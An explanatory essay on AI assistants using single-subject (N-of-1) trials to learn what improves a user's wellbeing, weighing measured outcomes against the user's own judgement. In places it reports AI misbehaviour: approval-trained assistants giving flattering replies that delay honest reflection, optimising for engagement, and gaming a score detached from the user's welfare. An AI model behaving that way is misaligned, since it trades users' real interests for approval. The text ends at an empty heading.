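# Learning what improves a person's wellbeing through single-subject experiments by AI assistants

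## What a single-subject experiment is, and what an assistant would have to learn

A single-subject experiment compares two or more conditions within one person by switching the person between them over time and measuring the same outcome under each. Doctors use these experiments to find out whether a drug helps a particular patient, and psychologists and teachers use them to see whether an intervention changes a person's behaviour. When the person switches back and forth several times, usually in random order, medical researchers call the experiment an N-of-1 trial, where N is the number of people in the study.

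An AI assistant, meaning software that converses with a user and carries out tasks on request, could run trials of this kind on everyday life. It can suggest a change, keep the schedule, ask how the day went and analyze the results. Such trials are attractive because assistants now learn what to do for people largely from what people ask for and approve of, which sometimes does them no good. Some people would therefore have the assistant test what helps, while others would leave the judgement to the person, who knows things about her own life that ratings don't capture. Another worry is that an assistant built to raise a score will find ways of raising it that have little to do with how the user's life is going.

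### A trial of evening walks

Suppose a user wonders whether a half-hour walk each evening would make her happier. The assistant proposes an eight-week trial. She walks every evening in four of the weeks and spends her evenings as usual in the other four. At nine each night the assistant asks her to rate how happy she was that day from 0 to 10. At the end it compares her average rating in the walking weeks with her average in the other weeks.

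Each week here is a period, a stretch of days under one condition. *CONSORT extension for reporting N-of-1 trials (CENT) 2015* (Shamseer, Sampson and colleagues, 2015), a guideline for writing up such trials, calls two periods, one of each kind, a pair. *Personalized Data Science and Personalized (N-of-1) Trials* (Duan, Norman and colleagues, 2022) gives the minimum as two pairs, or four periods. Many people will not want to go much beyond that. In the PREEMPT study, where patients with chronic pain designed their own trials, 64 chose four periods, 32 chose six and only 6 chose eight.

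The order of the weeks can create a false effect. Suppose walking does nothing for this user, but her mood falls by 0.2 points a week as autumn progresses, so that her four weekly averages are 7.0, 6.8, 6.6 and 6.4. If she walks in weeks 1 and 3, the walking weeks average 6.8 and the others 6.6, so walking appears to raise her mood by 0.2 points. If she walks in weeks 1 and 4, both averages are 6.7 and the false effect disappears. Duan and colleagues therefore suggest choosing at random between walk-none-none-walk and none-walk-walk-none, since both orders cancel a steady trend. Choosing at random also stops the user from saving her walks for weeks that were going to be pleasant anyway.

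Carryover is an effect of one period's condition that lasts into the next. If a week of walking leaves her sleeping better for some days after, the following week without walks looks better than it should, and the measured difference shrinks. The usual precaution is a washout, a gap between periods in which the old effect can fade. For example, the assistant might ignore the data from the first three days of every week. Statisticians can also build carryover into their models, but this requires more data.

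Another difficulty is blinding, which means keeping the person unaware of which condition she is in. A user who takes half-hour walks in some weeks knows which weeks those are, and she probably has a view about what walking should do for her. This can produce an expectancy effect, a change in experience or in ratings that comes from what the person expects. She may really feel better because she expects to, or she may feel the same and give a higher number, perhaps to please the assistant that suggested the walks. *The history and development of N of 1 trials* (Mirza, Punja and colleagues, 2017) lists both prior expectations and the desire to please among the reasons why doctors who informally "try out" a treatment so often conclude that it worked. In drug trials, a dummy pill that looks like the drug deals with much of this problem, but an evening walk has no obvious placebo.

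### From one unobservable effect to an average

The effect of walking in week 3 of the trial is the difference between the rating the user would give that week if she walked and the rating she would give if she did not, with the same weather and the same quarrels at work. Statisticians call these two ratings potential outcomes. Only one of them happens, so nobody can observe the effect, however good the measurements are. Daza (2026), in *A Primer on Digital Health N-of-1 Studies and Single-Case Designs*, treats this as the problem that all of clinical science starts from.

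The standard way around this problem in medicine is to randomly assign many people to two groups and compare the group averages. This gives an average effect, which can be near zero even if some of those people benefit a good deal and others are made worse off.

A single-subject experiment puts many periods in the place of many people. In a slightly simplified form of Daza's notation, let Yₜ(1) be the user's average rating in week t if she walks that week, and Yₜ(0) her average rating in the same week if she does not. The effect in week t is Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0). Over m weeks the personal effect, which Daza calls the average period treatment effect, is

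δ = (1/m) × Σ [ Yₜ(1) − Yₜ(0) ], summing over t = 1, …, m.

His full definition also averages over the different histories of treatment that might have come before each period, because last week's walks may affect this week's rating. Four weeks of invented data show what the assistant gets to see:

| Week | Condition | Rating with walks, Yₜ(1) | Rating without, Yₜ(0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Walks | 6.8 | ? |
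| 2 | No walks | ? | 6.1 |
| 3 | No walks | ? | 6.5 |
| 4 | Walks | 7.0 | ? |

The entries marked with question marks can never be observed. But because the weeks with walks were chosen at random, the observed weeks in each column can stand in for that column's missing entries, and the estimated effect is 6.9 − 6.3 = 0.6 points. Four weeks will seldom be enough to tell whether 0.6 points is more than her mood would have varied anyway.

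All this assumes that the effect recurs and stays fairly constant, so that the repeated weeks are measurements of the same thing. Daza breaks this assumption into three parts. The way the outcome depends on its causes has to keep the same form throughout. The outcome has to fluctuate around a steady level. And only a limited stretch of the past can affect the present, because otherwise no realistic amount of data would be enough. Even then, the result carries over only to times when outside conditions, such as the temperature, resemble those during the trial, so an effect measured in May is weak evidence about November.

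The result of such an experiment can depend on the statistical model, as it did in one of Daza's earlier studies. Two of the researchers each ran a trial on themselves, lasting eight three-day periods, while a sensor tracked their blood glucose. In some periods they slept no more than four hours on the first night and at least six on the next two, which served as washout. In the others they slept at least six hours every night. Only one of the two collected enough data to analyse. A first analysis found that lost sleep raised that person's glucose slightly (p = 0.023, meaning that if sleep had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference at least this large about 2% of the time). After the researchers adjusted their statistical model, they could no longer detect an effect (p = 0.66).

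The assumption that an effect will recur seems less safe for wellbeing than for glucose, since the thirtieth walk may be duller than the first. Duan and colleagues recommend these trials for conditions that are stable over time and treatments that take hold and wear off quickly. Walks, coffee, bedtimes and the number of notifications on a phone would fit. Moving to another city or having a child would not, because a person can't undo either the following week. An assistant could not run trials on changes like these, which probably make up a good part of what decides how a life goes.

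### Neighbouring designs

In medicine, "N-of-1 trial" means repeated switching between treatments in one participant, but behavioural scientists often use the term for a whole range of single-case designs, as Shamseer and colleagues point out. They do not consider randomisation essential even to the medical version, though it is the main protection against the trends and convenient choices described above.

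A reversal design, often written ABAB, alternates baseline and intervention phases in a fixed order, starting with a baseline and running each phase twice. The researcher takes many measurements within each phase. The evidence is persuasive when the outcome changes each time the condition does. Daza cites a planned study in which five factory workers in Portugal would spend the two intervention phases wearing a jacket and footwear that warn them about bad posture. The investigators allowed four weeks of washout before measuring the second baseline.

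Reversal is impossible when the intervention teaches a skill, because people cannot unlearn it for the experiment. Researchers can instead use a multiple-baseline design, in which several people each switch once from baseline to the intervention, at different times. If each person's outcome changes when that person starts, and not before, a shared cause such as a change in the weather is an unlikely explanation. Researchers can also stagger the start across several behaviours or settings of one person. To test whether a breathing exercise calms its user, an assistant might introduce it for work stress in week 3 and for bedtime in week 6.

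The micro-randomised trial probably looks most familiar to people who build software. Whenever there is an occasion to send a prompt ("time for a walk?"), the app randomly decides whether to send it, and this can happen to the same person many times. It differs from a large N-of-1 trial because the researchers then average over all the participants. Daza stresses that they want to estimate the effect of a prompt at a given decision point for the group. A company could learn in this way that walking prompts lift its users' mood a little on average without learning whether they help the woman in the example. Partial pooling is a compromise between group and individual analysis, which estimates her personal effect from her own data together with other people's. This makes the estimate more precise but risks making her look more like everybody else than she is.

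### Where the method came from

People compared treatments within one patient long before the method had a name. *Understanding Variation in Sets of N-of-1 Trials* describes an early example, in which Cushny and Peebles tried three sleeping drugs on inmates of an asylum at Kalamazoo. They gave each drug on several nights, with drug-free nights in between.

Hogben and Sim (1953) gave the first careful statement of the method in medicine, in *The self-controlled and self-recorded clinical trial for low grade morbidity*. They objected that comparing groups leaves out how much patients differ from each other, which may be what a doctor needs to know. They tested the drug prostigmine in one patient against both a stimulant and an inert sugar, with at least eight periods of each. Since the outcome was the patient's own record of symptoms, they kept both patient and clinician from knowing the sequence.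 Mirza and colleagues report that a later count found only 12 citations of the paper, and suspect this was because it appeared in a non-clinical journal.

Meanwhile, psychologists had been developing their own designs. According to *N‐of‐1 trials in clinical research* (De Carvalho, Simões and colleagues, 2025), single-case designs appeared in early experimental psychology and were then made systematic by researchers in behaviour analysis, the study of how surroundings and consequences shape what people and animals do. Medical researchers paid no attention to this work either until 1986, when *Determining Optimal Therapy*, by Guyatt, Sackett and colleagues, argued that ordinary treatment of a single patient resembles an experiment but is too open to bias to be a good one, and proposed randomised trials in individuals.

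Their proposal drew on the case of a man with badly controlled asthma who was taking several drugs, including theophylline. He alternated between theophylline and a placebo without knowing which was which, and kept a symptom diary. He ended the experiment after the second pair of periods because the answer already seemed clear to him. The doctors then checked which treatment he had taken in each period and found that he had been much worse on theophylline. He stayed off it, and his asthma improved even on a lower dose of steroids.

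### What assistants learn from now

In value learning, an AI system infers what it should pursue for a person from evidence about that person. Most of this evidence is of two kinds. A stated preference is what a person says she wants ("remind me to walk every evening"). A revealed preference is what her choices suggest she wants, as when she dismisses the reminder four nights out of five and watches videos. The two often conflict, and neither establishes whether walking or watching videos was better for her. For example, the man with asthma was taking theophylline, so a system that inferred his preferences from his behaviour would have gone on helping him to take it.

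Developers also train today's assistants on human ratings, using reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In outline, a language model produces two answers to the same request and a person marks the better one. The developers use many such comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. They choose the scores so that the probability of a person preferring answer 1 to answer 2 rises with the difference r₁ − r₂. They then adjust the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for changing too much from its original version.

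RLHF has made assistants much more useful, and single-subject experiments would not replace it for most purposes. But raters judge an answer just after reading it, so an answer that recommends evening walks can win the comparison because it is clear and kind, regardless of whether anyone slept better that month. The ratings also come from many people, so the reward model captures something closer to general taste than to one user's needs. A single-subject experiment would give the assistant evidence of how one person's days went when she followed a recommendation, compared with when she did not.

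### Which outcome to measure

The assistant needs a number to average, so recording what "happened" requires choosing what to measure. Wellbeing is how well a person's life goes for her. Philosophers usually sort theories of it into three families, and the numbers in the table above would differ depending on which family is used.

Hedonist theories hold that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and little suffering. On this view, a trial should measure how the user feels, ideally by asking at several random moments a day, since a single question at nine at night relies on the user's memory of the day. The 0-to-10 rating is a rough measure of how the user feels, and although rating scales have defects, here they are at least meant to measure the right thing.

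Desire theories hold that a person's life goes well when she gets what she wants, whether or not she feels anything when she gets it. The assistant would have to ask her before the trial what she is trying to do, and score her progress at the end of each period. If she most wants to finish a novel, the number of chapters she writes is a better outcome measure than how often she smiles. On this view, there is less for a trial to test, because her preferences already reveal much about the goal. The trial can test which habits help her reach it, since she may be wrong about that. Some desire theorists count only the wants she would have if she were well informed, in which case the assistant could not fully rely on her stated aims or her past choices.

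On objective-good theories, some things are good for a person even if she neither enjoys nor wants them. The usual candidates are health, friendship, knowledge and achievement. The trial would track measures such as physical fitness or hours spent with friends, some of which would need no self-report. Someone would still have to decide how to weigh these goods against each other, such as how many hours with friends make up for a chapter she didn't write, because the data can't settle that.

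The walks might raise the user's daily mood by half a point, take up the half hour in which she used to work on her novel, and give her regular company with a neighbour. The schedule and the subtraction would be the same under any theory of wellbeing, but the advice could differ. A hedonist would tell her to keep walking. If the novel matters more to her than her mood does, a desire theorist would tell her to stop, or to walk at another time. A believer in objective goods would have to weigh the neighbour and the exercise against the novel.

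Some of these theories are easier to test than others. A trial with weekly switches needs an outcome that can change within days and change back, as mood can. Friendships and novels take months to develop and do not return to where they started when the treatment stops. An assistant that chose its outcome for convenience would therefore tend to choose a hedonist one. A happiness rating is still some evidence on any of these views, because most people want to be happy and most lists of objective goods include enjoyment. The user and her assistant would have to decide before the first week how much it should count against the unwritten chapters.

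## The case for testing what helps a person instead of asking

Asking a user whether evening walks would make her happier takes seconds, while the trial takes eight weeks. Supporters of testing would argue that her answer is still only a prediction, and that people are bad at predicting what will make them happier, even though she knows more about her life than anyone else does. Her approval of the assistant's advice would not expose the mistake, since she gives it before she has lived with the results. Other people's experience of walking may not apply to her either.

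### Predicting one's own happiness

Psychologists call a prediction of one's own future feelings an affective forecast. Timothy Wilson and Daniel Gilbert found that people are usually right about whether an event will feel good or bad, but are worse at predicting how strongly they will feel and for how long, and mostly overestimate both. In *Immune Neglect* (1998), Gilbert, Wilson and colleagues asked assistant professors how happy they would be after getting or being denied tenure. The professors expected the decision to affect them for years, but people who had already been through it were about equally happy whichever way it had gone.

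Those who won tenure may have differed in other ways from those who were denied it. *Location, Location, Location* (Dunn, Wilson and Gilbert, 2003) avoided this problem by studying a university that assigned students to housing by lottery. The students expected to be much happier in a desirable house than in an undesirable one. A year later, students in desirable and undesirable houses differed little in happiness. One explanation is that a student who imagines living in an ugly building thinks about the building and forgets the friends, lectures and dinners that will fill most of her day.

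Researchers disagree about the size of the error. *Accuracy and Artifact* (Levine and colleagues, 2012) argued that part of it comes from the wording of the questions, because people predict how they will feel about an event and later report how they feel in general. Wilson and Gilbert rejected this. An assistant also could not test changes such as tenure or housing, so the case for testing depends on people being wrong about small, repeatable things as well. There is some evidence that they are. *Underestimating Nearby Nature* (Nisbet and Zelenski, 2011) found that students underestimated how much they would enjoy a short walk outdoors. Someone who has walked every evening for years will presumably predict better, so a trial is most useful for things the user has seldom tried.

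Even a person who has tried both options may choose the one that was worse while it lasted. Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, distinguish decision utility, the weight an outcome gets in someone's choices, from experienced utility, how good or bad the outcome feels as it happens. If u(t) is how good the person feels at moment t, the experienced utility of an episode lasting from 0 to T is, under their assumptions,

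U = ∫₀ᵀ u(t) dt.

*When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman et al., 1993) showed that people can prefer to repeat the more painful of two experiences. Volunteers held one hand in painfully cold water for 60 seconds. They held the other in equally cold water for 60 seconds, then for 30 more as the water warmed by about one degree, which still hurt. Although the longer episode involved more pain overall, about two thirds of the volunteers chose to repeat it rather than the shorter one. They seem to have judged each episode largely by its worst moment and its end, giving little weight to its length.

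An assistant that learned from these volunteers' choices would therefore schedule more pain for them. Whether that would be a mistake depends on the theory of wellbeing, because a desire theorist could say the volunteers got what they wanted. The experiment also raises a problem for the trial of evening walks, because the nightly ratings in that trial rely on memory.

### Stated priorities and ratings of AI answers

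People's descriptions of what they want from an assistant are not a very good guide either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. In PRISM, 1,396 people first rated how important various qualities of an AI answer were to them, such as being factual, safe or creative. Each person then held a handful of conversations, in which up to four language models answered the same opening prompt and the person rated every answer from 1 to 100. This produced 29,347 rated answers from 21 models.

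Length had the strongest link to the ratings, though the survey had never asked about it. An answer one standard deviation longer than the others scored 5.6 points higher, with other measured features held constant. Cautious phrases made almost no difference. Chen and colleagues also found that, on average, people who cared more about a quality did not give more weight to a measure of it in the text. For example, they tested whether people who valued factual answers gave higher ratings to answers with more names and numbers.

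The survey answers were still informative. People who prized a quality gave higher ratings to models that other participants saw as strong on that quality. Their priorities seem to have described the impression an answer makes, which a count of names and numbers captures poorly. Specific complaints were informative too. Participants who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. An assistant would apparently learn more by asking whether someone wants shorter or longer answers than by asking how much they value helpfulness.

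The analysis also gives little support to the idea that an assistant should watch people instead of asking them. A model fitted to everyone's pooled ratings ordered pairs of answers correctly 65.8% of the time. Adding the most useful personal information raised this by 0.13 percentage points, whether that information was a participant's written feedback or her earlier ratings of the same models. Using a better pooled model raised it by 1.11 points. People did differ in stable ways, but with a median of six conversations each, the estimates for any one person were close to useless. This is a reason to doubt that six or eight periods are enough to learn a personal effect. The ratings also measure only whether people approved of an answer, not whether it helped them.

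### Approval and later benefit

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning, that training on approval works when the user can judge success on the spot, as with a summary or a piece of code, but works less well for advice about how to live. Their example is a user who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. Each time, she would prefer the comforting reply ("they're probably just busy"), and that reply may be fine on its own. Over several weeks, though, such replies can delay an honest look at the situation, and ratings of single replies won't capture that delay.

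Part of the difficulty is credit assignment, or working out which of many earlier actions produced a late result. Regret or progress towards a goal shows up weeks after a conversation, if anyone records it at all, while approval arrives with every message. Training therefore drifts towards approval. Anderson and colleagues want companies to offer at least one opt-in mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing. The user would choose whether the assistant acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with her, or a coach that challenges her. When the assistant disagreed, it would briefly say why, and she could overrule it.

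They describe several training signals for such a mode, which take very different amounts of effort. The easiest is to score single replies for features that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user to tolerate uncertainty, though this would first require checking that these features predict real outcomes. A harder option is to build a model that predicts from part of a conversation how things will turn out. The hardest is to follow people up and prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret. They answer the objection that such follow-ups are noisy and intrusive by saying that the follow-ups would be optional and collect little data, and that companies already optimise for engagement, which also shapes people's lives and which nobody audits. They also consider leaving the training alone and changing only the product around the model, as critics might prefer, but they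 think a model trained for approval would keep undermining such changes.

Denton, Davani and colleagues at Google (2026) make a similar case in *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*. They use "alignment myopia" to mean the assumption that what people prefer in the moment is a good guide to what will benefit them and society over time. They review evidence on thinking, relationships, emotions and sense of agency, and in each area compare a quick benefit with a harm that may develop slowly. For example, a year-long study of cancer specialists found that AI first made them more productive and then gradually eroded their expertise. They call for training signals that cover months and years, while keeping short-term usefulness as one goal among several. Recommender systems, which pick the next video or post, show how this can go wrong. Platforms moved from counting clicks to optimising for "long-term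 value", but they usually measured this by whether people kept using the platform.

Both proposals would have developers measure how people are doing later on, without experiments on single users. Those measurements alone can't show what an assistant's advice contributed. A user who takes up walking in March may well be happier in May because the weather is better. Denton and colleagues acknowledge that people encounter AI alongside many other influences. Random switching between conditions would account for those influences for an outcome like mood, but not for the cancer specialists' expertise, which took months to erode.

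### A trial of AI advice

The best direct evidence on whether advice people approve of helps them comes from a trial by the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, and the company Limbic AI. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes the first version, in which 2,302 people in Britain talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. The latest version covers 6,474 British adults and adds Llama-3.3-70B and Gemini 3 Pro, according to *AIに人生相談、約8割が言われた通り行動 でも幸福度上がらず 英研究機関が6000人調査* (山下, 2026), a report on the Japanese news site ITmedia.

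Each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a topic. The researchers then randomly assigned people to one of nine conditions. In eight, the model discussed the person's problem, and the conditions varied in whether the model's instructions stressed safety, whether they asked for practical steps, and whether the model saw the participant's personal details. In the ninth, the control, people chatted about hobbies or interests. Everyone rated their mood and wellbeing before the conversation, right after it, and again two to three weeks later.

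Between 74.6% and 79.3% of people who had discussed a problem, depending on the condition, said at the follow-up that they had done what the model suggested, compared with 55.4% of those who had talked about hobbies. 山下 reports that more than 65% followed the advice even when it was risky enough to affect their lives. But the people who had discussed a problem were doing slightly worse than the hobbies group right after the conversation, and no better than that group two to three weeks later. The summary of the first version says that advice temporarily reduced wellbeing. According to *AIに人生相談した結果？* (2026), an account of the latest version on the Japanese personal site ぱふぅ家のホームページ, wellbeing briefly rose in both groups, but less in the advice group.

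People who said they had followed the advice reported higher wellbeing afterwards, but so did people in the control group who had followed a tip about their hobby. An assistant that checked in only with users who had taken its advice would have seen their ratings go up and concluded that the advice worked.

The control group also had a friendly conversation with a chatbot, so the trial can show only that talking to one about a problem helped no more than small talk did. The advice came from a single conversation, participants self-reported whether they had followed it, and all three models are older than the ones people use now. In the first version, participants whose model had their personal details followed its advice somewhat more often (77.7% against 73.6%) and reported higher wellbeing than those whose model did not. This suggests that fitting the advice to the person may help a little.

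### Where averages stop being useful

This trial's result is a group average, so it doesn't show whether the advice had no effect on anyone or helped some people and made others worse off. A user deciding whether to follow such advice would want to know which of these happened.

In *Personalization of Large Foundation Models for Health Interventions*, Konigorski, Vedder and colleagues (2026) describe three conditions under which a model trained on many people could still choose correctly for one. The same treatment might work for everyone all the time, or for everyone in a given situation that the model can recognise. Or the model might know enough about the person and the situation to have learned what is best for every combination of the two. They think a treatment almost never works for everyone all the time, and that the other two conditions require a great deal of information. As a warning,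 they cite a study of models that predicted how patients with schizophrenia would respond to treatment. The models did well within the trial that supplied their data but no better than chance on other trials of the same treatments.

That study shows that predictions can fail to transfer between groups of patients, but not that patients differ in what helps them. The response rates of only 40 to 60% for migraine treatments, which Konigorski and colleagues take as a sign that patients differ substantially, don't show this either. A drug that "works" in half of patients might always work for the same half, or it might work for all of them about half the time. Telling these possibilities apart requires giving the same people the treatment more than once, which is a reason to run trials within individuals. If walks turned out to help nearly everyone by about the same amount, a large group trial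 would answer the user's question better than eight weeks of her own data.

### From a ranked list to a personal trial

Konigorski and colleagues propose a framework that combines a large model with personal trials. The model, trained on data from many people, ranks the options for a particular person and estimates the probability that each is the best. Options whose probability passes a threshold go into an N-of-1 trial. The system then updates its estimates with the results and may test something else.

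The paper's worked example is Alice, an imaginary patient who has 12 migraine days a month despite trying several preventive drugs. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Option | Predicted efficacy | Probability of being best | Trial? (threshold 0.25) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnesium supplement | 0.72 | 0.30 | Yes |
| Regular sleep | 0.68 | 0.32 | Yes |
| Propranolol 40 mg | 0.65 | 0.15 | No |
| Less caffeine | 0.61 | 0.23 | No |

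Regular sleep has a lower predicted efficacy than magnesium but a slightly higher probability of being the best option. This can happen when an estimate is more uncertain, because the true effect is then more likely to be very good. The threshold is a strange measure of uncertainty, because the rule as written would also require a trial of an option with a 95% probability of being best, when there would be little left to learn. It would make more sense to ask how much a trial could be expected to improve Alice's choice, and whether that is worth three months of her time.

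Alice's trial compares magnesium, regular sleep and a placebo over six periods of two weeks, with each condition appearing once in each half in random order. She records her migraine days in an app, along with the intensity of her pain and her use of medication. The system then applies Bayes' rule, a formula for revising probabilities in the light of new data:

P(θ | Alice's data) ∝ P(Alice's data | θ) × P(θ | population).

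Here θ is how well a treatment works for Alice. The last term is the prior, the probability distribution for θ before the trial, based on other people's data. Multiplying it by the probability of her results given each possible θ gives the updated distribution, up to a constant factor.

The same calculation for the evening walks would be a form of partial pooling. Suppose walks raise other people's mood by 0.2 points on average, personal effects vary around this with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the user's trial gives an effect of 0.6 points with a standard error of 0.4. The combined estimate weights each figure by one over its squared uncertainty, which gives (0.2/0.09 + 0.6/0.16) / (1/0.09 + 1/0.16), or about 0.34 points. Her own data get just over a third of the weight. If she continued the trial until the standard error fell to 0.1 and the average effect stayed at 0.6, the estimate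 would rise to 0.56.

In the example, the analysis might find a 90% probability that magnesium prevents at least two of Alice's migraine days a month, and a 70% probability that regular sleep does. Twelve weeks of data would rarely justify such confidence on their own. Each condition gets only four weeks, in which Alice would normally have about 11 migraine days. If one day's migraine doesn't affect the next day's chances, and the prior contributes nothing, she would need to have about five on magnesium against 11 on placebo to reach 90%. An improvement that large is possible, but without one, most of the confidence would have to come from other people's data, which the trial was supposed to improve on.

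The proposal includes some sensible precautions. The system could run trials of lifestyle changes and supplements with informed consent, would need a clinician's oversight for common medicines, and would never set up trials of surgery or chemotherapy. Evening walks would be in the lowest-risk tier. Alice's records would stay on her device, and only anonymised results would leave it, if she agreed.

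### Trials of the assistant's own style

Konigorski and colleagues also propose that the assistant run trials on its own behavior. It could alternate between a formal and a casual manner, or between remembering earlier conversations and starting fresh, to see which suits the user. They list user satisfaction, task success and engagement as outcomes, and suggest also using signals such as how long the user stays and how often they accept a suggestion.

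None of these is wellbeing. Task success comes closest, because it concerns something the user was trying to do. Satisfaction is the approval that Anderson and colleagues consider misleading when the advice is about life, and recommender systems went wrong by optimising for engagement. Randomising within one person makes it clearer what changed the score, but doesn't make the score a better measure of wellbeing. A careful trial with engagement as its outcome would show which manner keeps this woman talking. To support the case for testing, the style trials would need an outcome outside the conversation, such as her evening mood or her progress on the novel.

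### What deployed assistants have tested

A brief search found no deployed assistant that has run randomised trials within individual users with wellbeing as the outcome. Companies may have run such trials without publishing them. Published work by companies and university researchers comes close in different ways.

Flourish, an app released in 2024, has a chatbot called Sunnie that suggests short wellbeing exercises. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) describes a six-week randomised trial of the app that measured the wellbeing of college students in the United States. The trial compared groups of people, as did a study of Bloom, a health coach built on a language model. Stanford (2026) reports that Bloom's users increased their physical activity by about as much as people who had a version without the language model, but their attitudes shifted more. They came to see exercise as something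 they could do and that made them feel better.

Trials on individuals have also measured other outcomes. In 2019 Mount Sinai, a hospital system in New York, released an app called N1 whose first experiment compared caffeine alone with caffeine plus L-theanine, a compound found in green tea. The app told users each morning which to take, then gave them brain teasers to measure creative thinking, processing speed and visual attention. The closest commercial product seems to be Outliyr, which designs on/off tests for its users and takes data from wearable devices. Its advertisement shows a 28-day test of magnesium that ends with advice to keep taking it because deep sleep was 23 minutes longer on magnesium nights. The advertisement also shows a test of morning walks in sunlight, still in progress.

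An app from 2019 could already tell people what to take each day and measure the result, so the software for the evening-walk trial looks quite feasible. A company running the trial would have to decide what counts as a good result, and accept that it might show the user would do better spending less time with the assistant.

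## The case for leaving the judgement to the person

Many people would say that the user should decide what counts as a good result, and that she should still have the last word after seeing the measurements. They think an assistant should pursue what she judges best after considering the matter, including any measured outcomes she finds relevant. They object to paternalism, which means steering someone for her own good without deferring to her view of what that good is. They are not defending learning from clicks and approval ratings, because a user's considered judgement can differ from both her first answer to a question and her habits.

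### Choosing something other than happiness

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) asked 2,699 people about imaginary choices: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 Cornell students. One choice was between a job paying $80,000 that allowed 7.5 hours of sleep a night and a job paying $140,000 that allowed 6. Most people said which job would give them a happier life and also which they would take. If someone's two answers differ, bad predictions of their own feelings can't explain the difference, because both answers rest on the same predictions.

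In 83% of cases, people would choose the option they expected to make them happier. The exceptions were mostly in one direction. In Denver, 12% of people expected to be happier in the job with more sleep but would take the better-paid one, and only 1% did the reverse. Among the students, the figures were 23% and 1%. Duty did not influence choices as consistently. When students chose between a concert and a birthday, those who gave up expected happiness mostly did so for the birthday, but in a similar choice in Denver, more people gave it up for the concert.

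The gap was much larger for important decisions. Among students who expected one option to make them happier, only 5% gave conflicting answers about whether to eat an apple or an orange, compared with 38% about whether to follow an interest or pursue a practical career. Nearly all of that 38% would take the career, although they expected to be happier following their interest.

The students also compared the options on 11 other aspects of life. With their own happiness held constant, sense of purpose best explained their choices, followed by control over their lives, their family's happiness and social status. Their own happiness mattered far more than any of these. It alone explained 38% of the variation in choices, and adding the other 11 aspects raised this only to 41%.

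Only 7% of the students said that any of their choices of the less happy option were mistakes, although 23% thought they would regret one. Many explained that they were putting family or a long-term goal first. The choices were hypothetical, and supporters of testing could reply that people who choose this way are mistaken, perhaps because a salary is easier to compare than a mood. But it is hard to call a choice a mistake when the person making it knows what she is giving up.

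Deferring to the person isn't simple either. Benjamin and colleagues also asked many of their respondents which option they would *want* themselves to choose, and in 28% of cases it wasn't the one they thought they would choose. An assistant that respected a user's judgement would have to ask both questions.

Happiness and choice agree more closely on small matters, such as which fruit to eat, than on large ones, such as which career to pursue. This gives some support to testing, because an assistant can only test small matters. If evening walks are like apples and oranges, a happiness rating may capture nearly everything the user cares about. It captures much less when a small habit affects something larger, for example when the walk takes up the half hour she used to spend on her novel.

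### Whether there is a true preference to find

An assistant that overrode someone's choices might still claim to be serving that person's own preferences, with the mistakes removed. Economists call this preference purification. They treat inconsistent choices as errors and try to work out what the person would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited mental ability and perfect self-control. Thaler and Sunstein's *Nudge* (2008), which aims to make people better off "as judged by themselves", made a version of this idea famous.

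Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, object that there may be no such preference. They cite an experiment in which students who owned a coffee mug would sell it for a median of $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. The two figures are inconsistent, but that doesn't show which one is the mistake.

Their main argument is about Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes whichever food is at the front of the display, whether it is cream cake or fruit. The manager wants to put the food Joe truly prefers at the front, so she tries to imagine what he would choose if he reasoned perfectly. This imaginary SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a computer's memory and Gandhi's self-control. He knows exactly what the cake would do to his health and how much he would enjoy it.

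This knowledge settles the choice only if there is a correct way to weigh health against enjoyment, and Infante and colleagues know of no argument that there must be one. If SuperReasoner's reasons leave the question open, he can take whatever is at the front, as Joe does, without making an error. Removing Joe's mistakes therefore may not reveal a stable preference. Purification assumes what they call an inner rational agent, a perfectly consistent chooser inside an error-prone human being, and they see no psychological basis for believing in one. Defining true preferences as whatever makes people happiest doesn't solve the problem, because people's judgements of their own happiness also depend on what they happen to be thinking about.

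They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. For example, people who pay more for identical electricity because the tariffs are confusing would rather pay less. A user who wants to improve her mood and wrongly expects walks not to help seems to be making the same kind of mistake, and a trial could correct it. Deciding whether a half-point gain in mood is worth leaving a chapter unwritten is more like choosing between cake and fruit, where neither choice is plainly a mistake.

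Philosophers and economists have tried to defend parts of the idea. Beck (2023), in *The Econ within or the Econ above?*, argues that purification doesn't require an inner agent if being rational means having attitudes that fit together, whatever process produced them. This may answer the psychological objection, but there could be several ways to make Joe's attitudes fit together, and the manager would still have to choose one.

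Bernheim and Rangel, in *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), use people's choices without assuming that every choice is sound. They separate the options from the conditions of the choice, such as the time of day or the order of the display. Roughly, option x is better than option y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available, whatever the conditions. If her choice changes with the conditions, the method leaves the two options unranked. An analyst can then discard choices the person made when she couldn't pay attention or process the information properly, and apply the rule to the rest. Infante and colleagues find the basic rule rather unhelpful because it leaves so many options unranked. But an assistant is better placed than an economist here, because it can ask the user about the options that remain unranked.

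Sugden went further in his book *The Community of Advantage* (2018), which judges policies by the opportunities they give people. He argues that having more options is in each person's interest, whether or not her preferences are consistent. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, he defends the claim that opportunity comes before welfare and before particular ingredients of welfare, such as health. Dold, van Emmerick and Fabian (2025), in *Taking psychology seriously*, call his criterion a step in the right direction but insufficient. It seems insufficient for an assistant. It would forbid the assistant to hide options from the user, but someone who asks whether to go for a walk tonight already has both options and wants advice.

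### What a measure leaves out

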